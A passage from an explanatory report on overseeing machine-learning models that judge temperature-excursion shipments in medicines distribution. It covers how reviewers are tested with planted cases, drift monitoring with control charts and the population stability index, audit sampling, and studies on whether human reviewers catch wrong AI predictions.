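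The qualified person also needs enough time. If shipments rise from 40 to 70 a day in December, reviewing them takes seven hours instead of four, and someone with other duties will start to hurry. The distributor should decide in advance who takes over the extra cases and accept that some boxes will wait. Cutting the time per case would weaken the safeguard just when the warehouse is busiest and other mistakes are more likely.

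A reviewer's power to refuse approval is worth little if a sales manager can overrule it. The warehouse software should block every shipment until the reviewer signs, and the reviewer should be able to keep stock on hold without anyone's permission. There will sometimes be good reason to lift a hold, for example when a hospital has no other supply. The Responsible Person should make that decision and record the reason under their own name.

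Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, recommend similar controls for drug manufacturing: only qualified staff may validate or override an output, each decision and override is logged, and the system is evaluated periodically. Their paper is a literature review, so it proposes a framework but does not measure how many errors such controls prevent.

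Where feasible, the reviewer should also record a decision before seeing the model's output. The software shows the trace, and the reviewer chooses to release, hold or reject and gives a reason. The software then shows the model's output. The reviewer can change the decision, but both versions stay in the record, and any remaining disagreement goes to a second person. None of the regulatory texts requires this order, but it follows from the purpose of the review, because someone who has already seen "pass" may look at the trace less critically. Researchers have run experiments to test how strong this effect is.

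Keeping the reviewers' decisions from before and after they see the model's verdict also shows whether the verdict misleads them. If reviewers often change a correct "hold" to "release", the distributor can retrain them or stop showing the verdict.

Reviewers can't always judge a case before seeing the model's output. When a model ranks shipments, each shipment's position in the list reveals part of the prediction. Order screening may involve too many orders for anyone to judge them all unaided. In those cases, the distributor could hide the model's output for a random tenth of the work and compare the decisions on that tenth with those on the rest.

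### Test cases with known answers

Planted test cases can justify a lower risk rating and also show whether a reviewer stays reliable over time. Someone outside the review team takes temperature records from shipments whose condition a laboratory has measured, gives them new shipment numbers and adds them to the day's work. The reviewer learns which cases were tests only after deciding on them.

PIC/S does not mention this method, but it is a reasonable way to monitor a reviewer "like any other manual process". Manufacturers already use vials with known defects to qualify the staff who inspect vials by eye.

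Suppose a reviewer caught 90% of compromised shipments during training, and the distributor then inserts 25 compromised cases each quarter, about two a week. A reviewer who still catches 90% will miss 2 or 3 of them on average. If the distributor investigates whenever the reviewer misses 6 or more, that reviewer will trigger a needless investigation in about 3% of quarters. If the reviewer's true rate has dropped to 70%, the distributor has about an 81% chance of noticing within one quarter. A fall from 90% to 85% would take much longer to detect.

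To test a reviewer, the distributor should insert sound shipments, including some that the model flagged, as well as the model's misses. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Invented shipments in an official record could alarm an inspector, so the written procedure should explain them and the software should label them as tests once the reviewer has decided. The software must also prevent a test decision from moving real stock. The invented shipments should look ordinary, with current product codes and familiar lanes. If reviewers learn to recognise them, they can give those records extra attention, and their test scores will overstate the quality of their everyday work.

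Even well-disguised test cases cover only the kinds of damage somebody has already identified. If a supplier thins the insulation in its boxes without telling anyone, each temperature record may still look plausible on its own, and the test cases will not have prepared the reviewer to notice that all the boxes have become slightly warmer.

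## The case for monitoring results in aggregate

The main argument for monitoring results in aggregate is that some errors look reasonable one at a time and appear only when people compare hundreds of results. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would miss them, because no single case contains the evidence. For example, a reviewer who sees one temperature record at a time may not notice that a supplier has thinned the insulation in its boxes, but the difference is hard to overlook when someone compares 200 records from before the change with 200 from after it.

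### Hundreds of plausible ratings

The best example comes from manufacturing, where the tool described earlier had learned from a site making sterile products and rated a packaging site's incidents too low. Sachin Bhandari reported in Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026 that the tool read each incident report, asked the person reporting it a few questions and proposed a risk rating. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable.

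Bhandari and his client found the fault only in a periodic review, when they compared a few months of ratings by site and saw that the packaging site had no high ones.

If 10% of incidents at a typical site are high-risk, ten in a row without a high rating would happen by chance about 35% of the time, so a reviewer who sees a few incidents a week would have little evidence of a problem. Fifty in a row would happen only 0.5% of the time. Even that would not prove the model was at fault, since packaging incidents might really be less risky. The team had to investigate further to learn that the model had never been trained on that site's data.

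This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, so it shows that such an error can happen but not how common it is. The team could also reread the incident reports and rate them again, but a distributor can't determine whether a shipment lost potency by rereading its temperature record.

### Clauses 10.3 and 10.4

Draft Annex 22 would require manufacturers to do this kind of monitoring. Clause 10.3 calls for regular monitoring of a model's performance, "as defined by its metrics", to detect changes in the system. PIC/S gives the example of a change in lighting, which could affect a model that inspects vials by camera. Under clause 10.4, manufacturers would regularly check that the input data still fall within the intended use, and define metrics for any drift. The European Commission describes the result as continuous oversight.

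Clause 10.4 is easier for a distributor to follow by analogy, because it requires only data the distributor already has. Clause 10.3 is harder because sensitivity, one of the metrics the draft suggests, can't be calculated without knowing which passed shipments were bad. The draft doesn't explain how to find that out once the model is in use.

Neither clause sets a frequency, an alarm level or a response, so the company has to choose them. Arif Azad, a validation director at Pfizer, says in Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk* that teams often underestimate drift. He says a company should define its monitoring before routine use begins.

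### Flags, errors and overrides

A control chart plots a figure, such as the monthly number of flags, between limits calculated from earlier months. The model in the running example raises about 49 flags a month. If months differ only by chance, nearly all counts will fall between the limits of 29 and 69. If a new carrier raised the share of compromised shipments from 1% to 3%, the average would rise to 64 flags, which is still inside the limits, and only about one month in four would exceed them.

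A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting small, lasting changes. Each month, staff add the number of flags to a running total and subtract a reference value, such as 57, which is about halfway between the old and new averages. If the result is below zero, they reset it to zero. With 64 flags every month, the total rises to 7, 14 and then 21, so it passes an alarm level of 15 in the third month. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites earlier projects that used CUSUM charts to monitor AI performance and detect unusual inputs.

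Neither chart would help much in detecting a drop in the model's sensitivity from 95% to 60%, because the model would raise about 3 fewer flags a month and the count normally varies by about 7.

Predictions of box temperature are easier to monitor because loggers record the actual temperature. Suppose the unrecorded depot stop from the earlier example makes the predictions 2 °C too low on one lane, which carries 20 of the month's 833 shipments. The average error across all lanes shifts by only 0.05 °C, which nobody would notice. Errors normally vary by about 1.5 °C from box to box, so five shipments on the affected lane are enough for the error to stand out.

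Splitting the results by lane and season also produces more false alarms. With 40 lanes and a 5% monthly false-alarm rate on each, about two lanes a month will trigger an alarm when nothing is wrong. Splitting the results is still worthwhile because performance can differ between groups. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, one participant described a model that performed very well on one group and failed on others.

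Override rates measure how often reviewers disagree with the model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides as a warning sign, along with excessive alerts and poor results in subgroups. But a low rate can be just as worrying. In the running example, 84% of flags are false alarms, so reviewers who examine them should overturn most. If they overturn only 20%, they are probably rejecting a lot of sound stock, unless the share of compromised shipments has risen sharply. At the packaging site, a low override rate would have looked like evidence that the tool worked. Planted test cases can help a distributor tell whether reviewers actually agree with the model or aren't paying attention.

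Some early warnings come from the input data rather than the predictions. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in a large healthcare organisation. Their parameters, decision thresholds and intended use stayed the same, yet none consistently maintained its validation performance in routine use. Missing inputs and late data gave early warning of trouble, while outcome-based monitoring lagged because staff recorded outcomes late. Changes in the patient population were a weaker signal. These associations come from one organisation and don't prove that missing data caused the decline, but they suggest that a distributor should track how many temperature readings its software fills in and how long each logger takes to upload its record, both of which it can measure immediately.

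### The population stability index

One possible metric for input drift is the population stability index (PSI). Banks use it to check whether current borrowers resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. A distributor would divide its shipments into groups and compare each group's share in an earlier period, pᵢ, with its share now, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Suppose the share of shipments that travel in hot weather rises from 10% to 25%, so the share of all others falls from 90% to 75%. With these two groups, or bins, the index is

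(0.25 − 0.10) × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.10) + (0.75 − 0.90) × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.1374 + 0.0273 ≈ 0.165.

By the usual rule, staff take no action when the population stability index is below 0.10, investigate when it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and treat a value above 0.25 as a major change. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to a 1994 work on credit scoring and consider them arbitrary, because they correspond to no defined size of shift and ignore the number of cases. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, also notes that people use them without reference to error rates.

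Chance alone pushes the index above zero. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that the right alarm level falls as the number of cases grows and rises with the number of groups. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) show in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* that, if nothing has really changed, the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of groups and n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods.

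The table applies this formula to a distributor that compares each period with an earlier year of 10,000 shipments. It gives the level that the index would exceed by chance 5% of the time.

| Shipments in the current period | Two groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.171 |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| 833 (an average month) | 0.005 | 0.022 |

An index of 0.165 is clear evidence of change with two groups, but with ten groups and 100 shipments the same value could easily arise by chance. In an average month with two groups, even a rise from 10% to just over 12% would exceed the chance level, although it may be too small to matter. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each period, and their formula assumes that cases are independent. Shipments on a hot day share the same weather, so the true chance levels for weather are higher than those in the table.

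Potgieter and colleagues simulated using a fixed threshold of 0.25 for the index. With 50 cases, ten groups and no shift, the index reached the threshold about 24% of the time. With 500 cases and a moderate shift, it almost never did, but the true index in that simulation was 0.10, so most samples would still fall in the range that calls for investigation.

False alarms add up when a company checks for drift every day, and staff who get one every morning will soon ignore them. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring without any drift, using a public dataset on incomes and an alarm level of 0.2. With 100 records a day, the index raised an alarm on 29 of the 30 days. With 200, it did so on an average of 1.6 days. The exact figures may not carry over to other data, but the distributor in the running example sends only about 40 shipments a day, so it should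 calculate the index monthly.

The choice of groups also matters because the index doesn't measure changes within a group. If "hot" means above 25 °C, a summer in which hot days average 37 °C instead of 27 °C won't change the index. The index also doesn't show whether hot-weather shipments rose or fell. A fall from 25% to 10% produces the same 0.165 as a rise from 10% to 25%, although cooler weather makes overheating less likely. If the distributor compares July with the whole previous year, it will get an alarm every summer, so it should compare July with earlier Julys.

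### Drift without loss of accuracy

The index can be high even when the model is as accurate as before. A model that assesses a shipment from its temperature record may work as well in July as in May, because a given amount of heat damages a vaccine equally in both months. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) notes that some shifts in data cause no significant loss of performance. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) explains that this can happen when the inputs shift within each class but the boundary between the classes doesn't move. An alarm based only on inputs may then lead a company to retrain a model that still works.

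Input drift can also make a model perform worse, even if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes a fraud detector whose performance declined over four successive periods, although the researchers found no significant change in how the inputs related to fraud. A temperature model trained on mild weather could fail in a heatwave for the same reason. In the depot example, by contrast, the model became less accurate without any drift in its recorded inputs.

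Only outcomes can show whether a model's predictions have become less accurate. The US Veterans Health Administration had outcome data for its national risk model, which predicted hospital admission and death. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that the model's sensitivity, false-alarm rate and share of correct flags all worsened between 2016 and 2021, and links this to changes in patients' characteristics and in how often the outcomes occurred. A distributor that saw signs of a similar decline would have to collect the outcomes itself, with extra loggers for a temperature model or laboratory tests for an excursion model.

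### Auditing what the model passed

A distributor could try to estimate its misses without a laboratory by using the model's scores. If the 9,410 passed shipments in the running example have an average estimated risk of 0.05%, about 5 of them should be compromised. The weakness of such estimates is that they rely on the model's confidence instead of true outcomes (*FMMO*, 2026), so if the scores are wrong, the estimate will also be wrong.

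The more direct method is to test a sample of passed shipments. With 5 misses among 9,410, the chance that a random audit of 300 includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 300/9,410)⁵ ≈ 15%.

So the audit will usually find no missed shipments, and a clean result is only weak evidence that the model misses few. Even if the model missed 92 compromised shipments, about half of the total, an audit of this size would have about a 5% chance of finding none of them.

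The distributor is more likely to find misses if it concentrates on new lanes and on shipments that the model passed with low confidence. Suppose 1,000 of the passed shipments are in one of these groups, and they include 4 of the 5 misses. The table compares three ways to choose the 300 shipments. The last two columns give the average estimate of yearly misses (the true number is 5).

| Shipments audited | Chance of finding a miss | Estimate without weights | Estimate with weights |
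|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 15% | 5 | 5 |
| 200 from the suspicious group, 100 from the rest | 60% | 25 | 5 |
| 300 from the suspicious group | 76% | 38 | 4 |

Targeting suspicious shipments biases the estimate, because the audited shipments are worse than average. Staff who apply the miss rate from the suspicious group to all 9,410 shipments will report 38 misses a year on average. To correct this, they have to weight each miss by the number of shipments it represents. In the mixed audit they test one in five suspicious shipments, so a miss found there counts as 5, while a miss among the others counts as 84. The weighted estimate is right on average but unstable, since a single miss in the second group adds 84 to the year's total.

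An audit of only the suspicious group can never find the fifth miss, so some of the sample should always come from the rest.

The distributor may also be wrong about which shipments are suspicious. If the group of 1,000 contained only 1 of the 5 misses, the mixed audit would have about a 24% chance of finding a miss. That is higher than the chance with a purely random audit, but much lower than the 60% in the table.

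### Harm before the alarm

Pharmacies may already have the product by the time monitoring reveals a pattern. This delay matters less for demand forecasts, which planners can correct with the next order. *DriftGuard* (2026), which deals with supply-chain forecasting, reports that a detector based on forecast errors took 12 days to recognise a change. Statistical tests took 6 days but raised more false alarms, and a combination of detectors took 4.2 days on average. A distributor can't expect to detect a pattern of missed excursions nearly that quickly, because it learns so few of the outcomes.

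Suppose a new fault lets through one extra compromised shipment a week, and pharmacies use up each shipment evenly over four weeks. In the next table, we also assume, optimistically, that a recall retrieves everything still unused.

| | Released before discovery | Recovered by recall | Already used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found after 12 weeks | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Found after 4 weeks | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Found after 4 weeks, with every shipment held for a week | 3 | About 2 | About 1 |

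Faster detection makes by far the biggest difference. A recall recovers only about two shipments' worth of product in each case, because pharmacies have already used the rest. It may also pull back sound stock and cause a shortage. Holding every shipment for a week prevents about one more bad shipment from reaching patients, but it keeps around 200 shipments in quarantine at all times, delays deliveries and uses up shelf life.

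A hold makes more sense when it is short and covers only the riskiest shipments. The distributor could quarantine the first 20 boxes on a new lane until staff have compared the logger readings with the model's predictions. If the check depends on a potency test that takes three weeks, a one-week hold will end before the result arrives.

Monitoring can also start before anyone acts on the model's predictions. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a silent trial, in which the live model makes predictions that its users don't see. Staff at a distributor would keep judging shipments by the old method during the trial. Within weeks, the trial could show that the software receives no readings from one type of logger, or that one lane gets three times the usual share of flags. The length of a trial depends partly on how often the outcome occurs, so a trial that also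 measured sensitivity would take many months.

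## Do human reviewers catch wrong predictions?

Supporters of human approval expect a qualified person to notice when a model is wrong. Those who prefer testing or aggregate monitoring doubt that reviewers notice often enough. Much of the dispute is about what share of the model's misses a reviewer catches. The reviewer of a model with 95% sensitivity has to catch 80% of its misses to match a model with 99% sensitivity and no review.

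No published study appears to have measured what share of wrong predictions about temperature excursions human reviewers catch. Researchers have measured similar things among pharmacists, pathologists and radiologists, and others have studied what happens when company planners change a demand forecast.

### People with AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. To combine tasks with different scoring, it expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

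*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the same meta-analysis that human-AI combinations gained (g = 0.46) when the person was better than the AI and lost (g = −0.54) when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Judging an excursion is a decision task. The loss was less certain in newer work, since the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

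In *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up covering 420 papers on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern in almost entirely different experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

This second analysis is weaker evidence for distributors because it excluded simple predictive models, the kind they are most likely to use to check temperature records. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

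If a distributor's staff judge excursions without a model, giving them one will probably help. If a good model already releases shipments alone, adding a reviewer who can overrule both its releases and its rejections may make the results worse. But overall accuracy can hide the error that matters most for patients, which is releasing a compromised shipment. A reviewer might lower accuracy by rejecting sound stock and still stop several compromised shipments.

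### What people do with wrong advice

Other experiments look separately at cases where the AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the most alarming, an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The AI's first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. The study shows how far people can be misled, but it doesn't measure how often a real product misleads them, because the researchers invented the AI and its suggestions.

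Some later experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and corrected a wrong one after right advice in 29. Time pressure did not change how often they switched to a wrong judgement, but it seemed to make those errors larger.

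In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants who interpreted X-rays gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point.

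The participants in one pilot, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, according to *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. This is the highest rate among the recent studies. The paper contrasts it with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI.

The rates vary partly because researchers calculate them differently. The 7% in the tumour study is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. The nurses' 50% is a share of only the wrong recommendations, which is closer to what a distributor needs to know.

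The type of error matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias can lead people to act on incorrect advice or to overlook a problem that a system fails to flag. The West Point experiment tested only responses to incorrect advice. A missed excursion is closer to an unflagged problem, because the reviewer has to find it without an alarm from the model.

### When the reviewer finds the same cases difficult

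A reviewer can also agree with a wrong prediction without being misled by it. In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), readers diagnosed lung samples with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the readers gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120. The reader had been right without the model in only 12 of the 93, and had already been wrong in the other 81.

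The trial's totals imply that unaided readers were wrong about 17% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated to the model's, they would have been wrong in about 21 of the 120 cases the model got wrong, but they were wrong in at least 81. The readers caught at most 27 of the model's 120 errors, or 22.5%, mainly because the samples the model got wrong were also difficult for them.

The model still helped far more often than it hurt, since readers corrected 477 wrong diagnoses with its help and lost accuracy in 32. The 120 errors may also come from far fewer samples, each read by several people. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt any calculation that treats the reviewer's errors as independent of the model's. Training staff to resist automation bias would have prevented at most 12 of the 93 shared errors.

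In distribution, too, reviewers will probably miss some of the model's errors because the same cases are hard for both. If a vaccine spent three hours just below freezing, the temperature trace may not show whether it was damaged, so the model may predict wrongly and a person reading the trace may miss the error. A reviewer is more likely to catch it with evidence the model lacks, such as a report of a crushed box.

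Predictions may also be easier to review when the model reports how uncertain it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often people working with the AI were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone.

### Pharmacists checking filled prescriptions

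*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to medicines distribution, a trial with 30 US pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared 200 photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle, with AI advice for half of them. For 15 pharmacists, the advice showed only whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and scoring matched. The other 15 also saw a chart of the model's confidence.

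The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Bottle and advice | No AI | Advice only | Advice with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, model advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, model advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, model advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, model advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

When the model missed a wrong drug, pharmacists caught it 76.7% or 83.3% of the time, close to the 80% the distributor in the running example would need. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the model's confidence protected against bad advice.

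The evidence for that protection is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles that the model wrongly advised accepting, so the percentages come from 23 of 30 and 25 of 30 decisions. With 23 out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 90%, and even this range is too narrow because everyone judged the same two bottles. The trial therefore can't show whether wrong advice made pharmacists less accurate than they were alone.

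The evidence on false alarms is better, because each pharmacist saw 16 sound bottles with incorrect AI advice to reject them. Both groups rejected more sound bottles than pharmacists did without AI. The comparison is still imperfect, because the bottles judged without AI were different.

The task was also easier than judging an excursion, because the answer was visible in the photographs. A person reading a temperature trace has no reference image that shows whether a vaccine is still potent. People still miss some errors when the answer is visible and they get no misleading advice. *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* cites an earlier simulation in which unaided people caught between 88.2% and 94.2% of wrongly filled prescriptions.

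Eye-tracking data from the same 30 pharmacists suggest that they did not click through without looking. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, found that the AI did not reduce how often the pharmacists looked at the filled bottle, and that they looked at the images for longer when the advice was wrong. A log showing that a reviewer spent enough time on each shipment is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer caught the errors.

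It's also unclear whether reviewers do better if they see the advice only after making their own decision. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies with opposite results. Physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came afterwards, but veterinary radiologists did worse because they rarely changed their first judgement.

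In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 50 pharmacists lost more trust in the AI when it wrongly challenged a decision they had already made than when it gave the same wrong advice before they decided. The study measured trust, not how many errors they caught. But in the running example, 84% of flags are false alarms, so reviewers might lose enough trust to start dismissing correct flags.

### Two sets of errors in one warehouse

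In the running example, reviewers who see only the flagged shipments and wrongly release 10% of the compromised ones raise the number that go out each year from 5 to 14 or 15. In general, with C compromised shipments, a model sensitivity of s, and a share e of correctly flagged shipments that reviewers wrongly release,

compromised shipments released = C × [(1 − s) + s × e].

This kind of review can save good stock but can't recover the model's misses, so all 5 still go out even if e is zero.

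The pharmacists' results allow a rough estimate of the errors of a reviewer who sees the model's verdict on every shipment and makes the final decision. With advice only, the reviewer would wrongly release 7.8 of the 95 compromised shipments that the model flags (8.2%) and 1.2 of the 5 that it misses (7 in 30).

| Arrangement | Compromised shipments released | Sound shipments stopped |
|---|---|---|
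| Model alone | 5 | 495 |
| Person alone | 18.8 | 535 |
| Person with the model's advice | 9.0 | 168 |
| Person with advice and confidence | 4.5 | 623 |

The figures come from a different task and small groups, so they only illustrate how the errors combine. A reviewer with advice releases about half as many compromised shipments as a reviewer alone, but almost twice as many as the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in both meta-analyses. Showing the reviewer the model's confidence reduces that number to about the model's level, but the reviewer then stops more sound stock than under any other arrangement in the table.

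Most of the 9 compromised shipments go out because the reviewer overrules a correct flag, and only 1.2 because the reviewer trusts a wrong pass. If nobody could overrule a flag, only those 1.2 would go out, but the distributor would stop about 570 sound shipments. If reviewers also caught only 22.5% of the misses, as in the lung trial, 3.9 compromised shipments would go out instead of 1.2, even with a person examining all 10,000.

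Real misses are also far rarer than those in the pharmacist trial, where the model wrongly advised accepting 2 bottles in every 100. The running example has one miss in 2,000 shipments, so a reviewer who handles 40 a day would see one about every ten weeks. People's attention tends to fade during repetitive work, and an hour-long experiment can't show how alert they would be after ten weeks of correct passes.

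### An early hospital study of medication orders

In 2020 a children's and maternity hospital in Montreal tried a model that looked for unusual medication orders. In *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions* (Hogue, Chen and colleagues, 2020), 25 pharmacists rated 12,471 orders as typical or atypical before seeing the model's predictions. They rated 631 as atypical. The model flagged only 166 of these, a sensitivity of 26%, so a pharmacist who read only the flagged orders would have missed the other 465. The model also flagged 304 orders that the pharmacists considered typical.

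In the study's most useful result for this question, the model rated as typical 66 complete patient medication lists that pharmacists had rated atypical. After seeing the predictions, the pharmacists disagreed with only 38 of the model's "typical" ratings. The study does not show whether pharmacists catch errors, because their own ratings were the standard for correctness, and the model is long out of date.

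The number of apparent misses fell by 28, or 42%, although the model's output had not changed. The pharmacists may have recognised that their first ratings were too strict, or they may have deferred to the model, and nobody can tell which without an independent check. A distributor that evaluates its model by asking reviewers whether they agree with it would have the same problem.

### Planners who change demand forecasts

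The best evidence from daily business comes from demand planning, where sales figures soon show whether adjusting a forecast helped. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, including a drug maker. Planners could adjust a computer's forecast, and in three of the four companies their adjustments improved accuracy on average.

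Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. A planner who makes a large change usually has a specific reason, such as a hospital switching to another supplier. Small changes may only be reactions to ordinary variation. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests planners were too optimistic.

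Later work on a pharmaceutical company was less favourable to the planners. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) found that expert-adjusted forecasts for individual products were at best as accurate as the model's and often less accurate. The experts gave too much weight to their own judgement.

Overrides of stock decisions also have mixed results. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profit on average but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. Past sales are a poor guide for such products, so the merchants' own knowledge was more useful.

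A medicines wholesaler could make the same comparison by recording every override with its size, direction and reason. When it scores the overrides, it should count unfilled orders as demand. Otherwise, a planner who correctly raised a forecast before a stock-out will appear to have forecast too much demand.

We can infer little about excursions from the results. A planner who overestimates demand in May can see the unsold stock in June, but excursion reviewers rarely get such feedback, so experience alone may not make them better at catching misses.

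### Rules that assume a capable reviewer

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that lawmakers rely on reviewers without checking that people can do the job. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse by giving agencies and vendors a false sense of security and letting them avoid responsibility for a faulty algorithm. He proposes that agencies show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

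Imperfect reviewers may still be useful. In the pharmacist trial, people caught most of the wrong drugs that the model missed, although there were only two such bottles. An employer can give reviewers more time, better evidence and the power to refuse. Green's conclusion is about existing policies and doesn't rule out a better arrangement. However, the lung trial suggests that better working conditions won't help much with cases reviewers can't judge even without the model.

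Another reply is that medicines distributors can test their reviewers more easily than many government agencies can, because a laboratory can supply the right answers for planted cases. The distributor would still have to produce the evidence before relying on the review, which is Green's main demand.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat the reviewer's success rate as something to measure or openly assume, and calculate how low it can go before the whole system misses its target. They tested 16 software agents on 750 clinical audit cases, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent reported a confidence level, and cases below a chosen level went to a reviewer.

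Chatrath and colleagues did not test human reviewers. They assumed that a reviewer would resolve 90% of cases correctly, and calculated what share of cases each agent would have to pass on to meet a range of reliability targets. The average share was 53.0%, and it rose to 76.3% when they lowered the assumed success rate to 80%. At the lower rate, the agent would have to pass on every case in 311 of the 496 combinations of agent and target.

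A small example shows why the effect is so large. If a is the share of cases the agent gets right among those it keeps, h is the reviewer's success rate and x is the share of cases that go to review, then

overall success = (1 − x) × a + x × h.

Suppose the agent is right in 74% of the cases it keeps and the target is 78% overall. If reviewers are right in 90% of the cases they review (h = 90%), each reviewed case adds 16 points over an unreviewed one, so 25% of cases need review. If h is 80%, each adds only 6 points, so 67% need review. In the actual tests, as agents passed on more cases, they also tended to be right more often in the ones they kept.

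The highest target in the analysis was 85%, which would be far too low for releasing vaccines. The percentages don't apply to temperature models, but the arithmetic does if the reviewer makes the final decision on the cases passed on. A distributor that assumes 90% success and gets 80% will plan for too few reviewers or release more bad stock than it expects.

### A trial that would settle the question for excursions

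The evidence lacks a trial in which reviewers judge real temperature records from shipments whose condition a laboratory has measured. Such a trial should include sound shipments, compromised shipments that the model flagged and, most importantly, compromised shipments that the model passed. If reviewers catch around 80% of the compromised shipments that the model passed, researchers would need about 60 different shipments of this kind to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points.

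The hardest part of testing reviewers is collecting enough of the model's misses. A model with 95% sensitivity misses 1 compromised shipment in 20, so collecting 60 misses takes about 1,200 compromised shipments. If researchers stage borderline excursions in a climate chamber and the model misses 10% of them, they need about 600, but the result would describe reviewers' performance only on borderline cases. Several distributors could share the work.

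The researchers should hide these cases in the reviewers' normal work, since people may be more alert in a one-hour test. At two misses a week, each reviewer would finish in about 30 weeks. For each case, the researchers would randomly choose whether the reviewer sees the verdict from the start, only after recording a decision, or not at all. Different reviewers would judge the same case under different conditions, so that difficult cases don't all end up in one group.

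The main result would be the share of misses that reviewers caught under each condition. The researchers should also report how many correct flags reviewers overruled and how much sound stock they rejected, because the warehouse calculation shows that a high catch rate alone is not enough. If reviewers caught at least 80% of the misses and seldom overruled a correct flag, a distributor would have good reason to accept less testing of the model. At a catch rate near the lung trial's 22.5%, 1,000 hours of review a year would prevent about one bad release, and the distributor would probably do better to spend the money on testing the model.

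## Should a model stay frozen once it is in use?

A distributor that can't rely on reviewers to catch wrong predictions depends more on the model, and on whether last year's test results still apply to it. If the model is frozen, the version in use is the one that passed the test. But carriers, boxes and weather keep changing, and a frozen model can't adjust to those changes.

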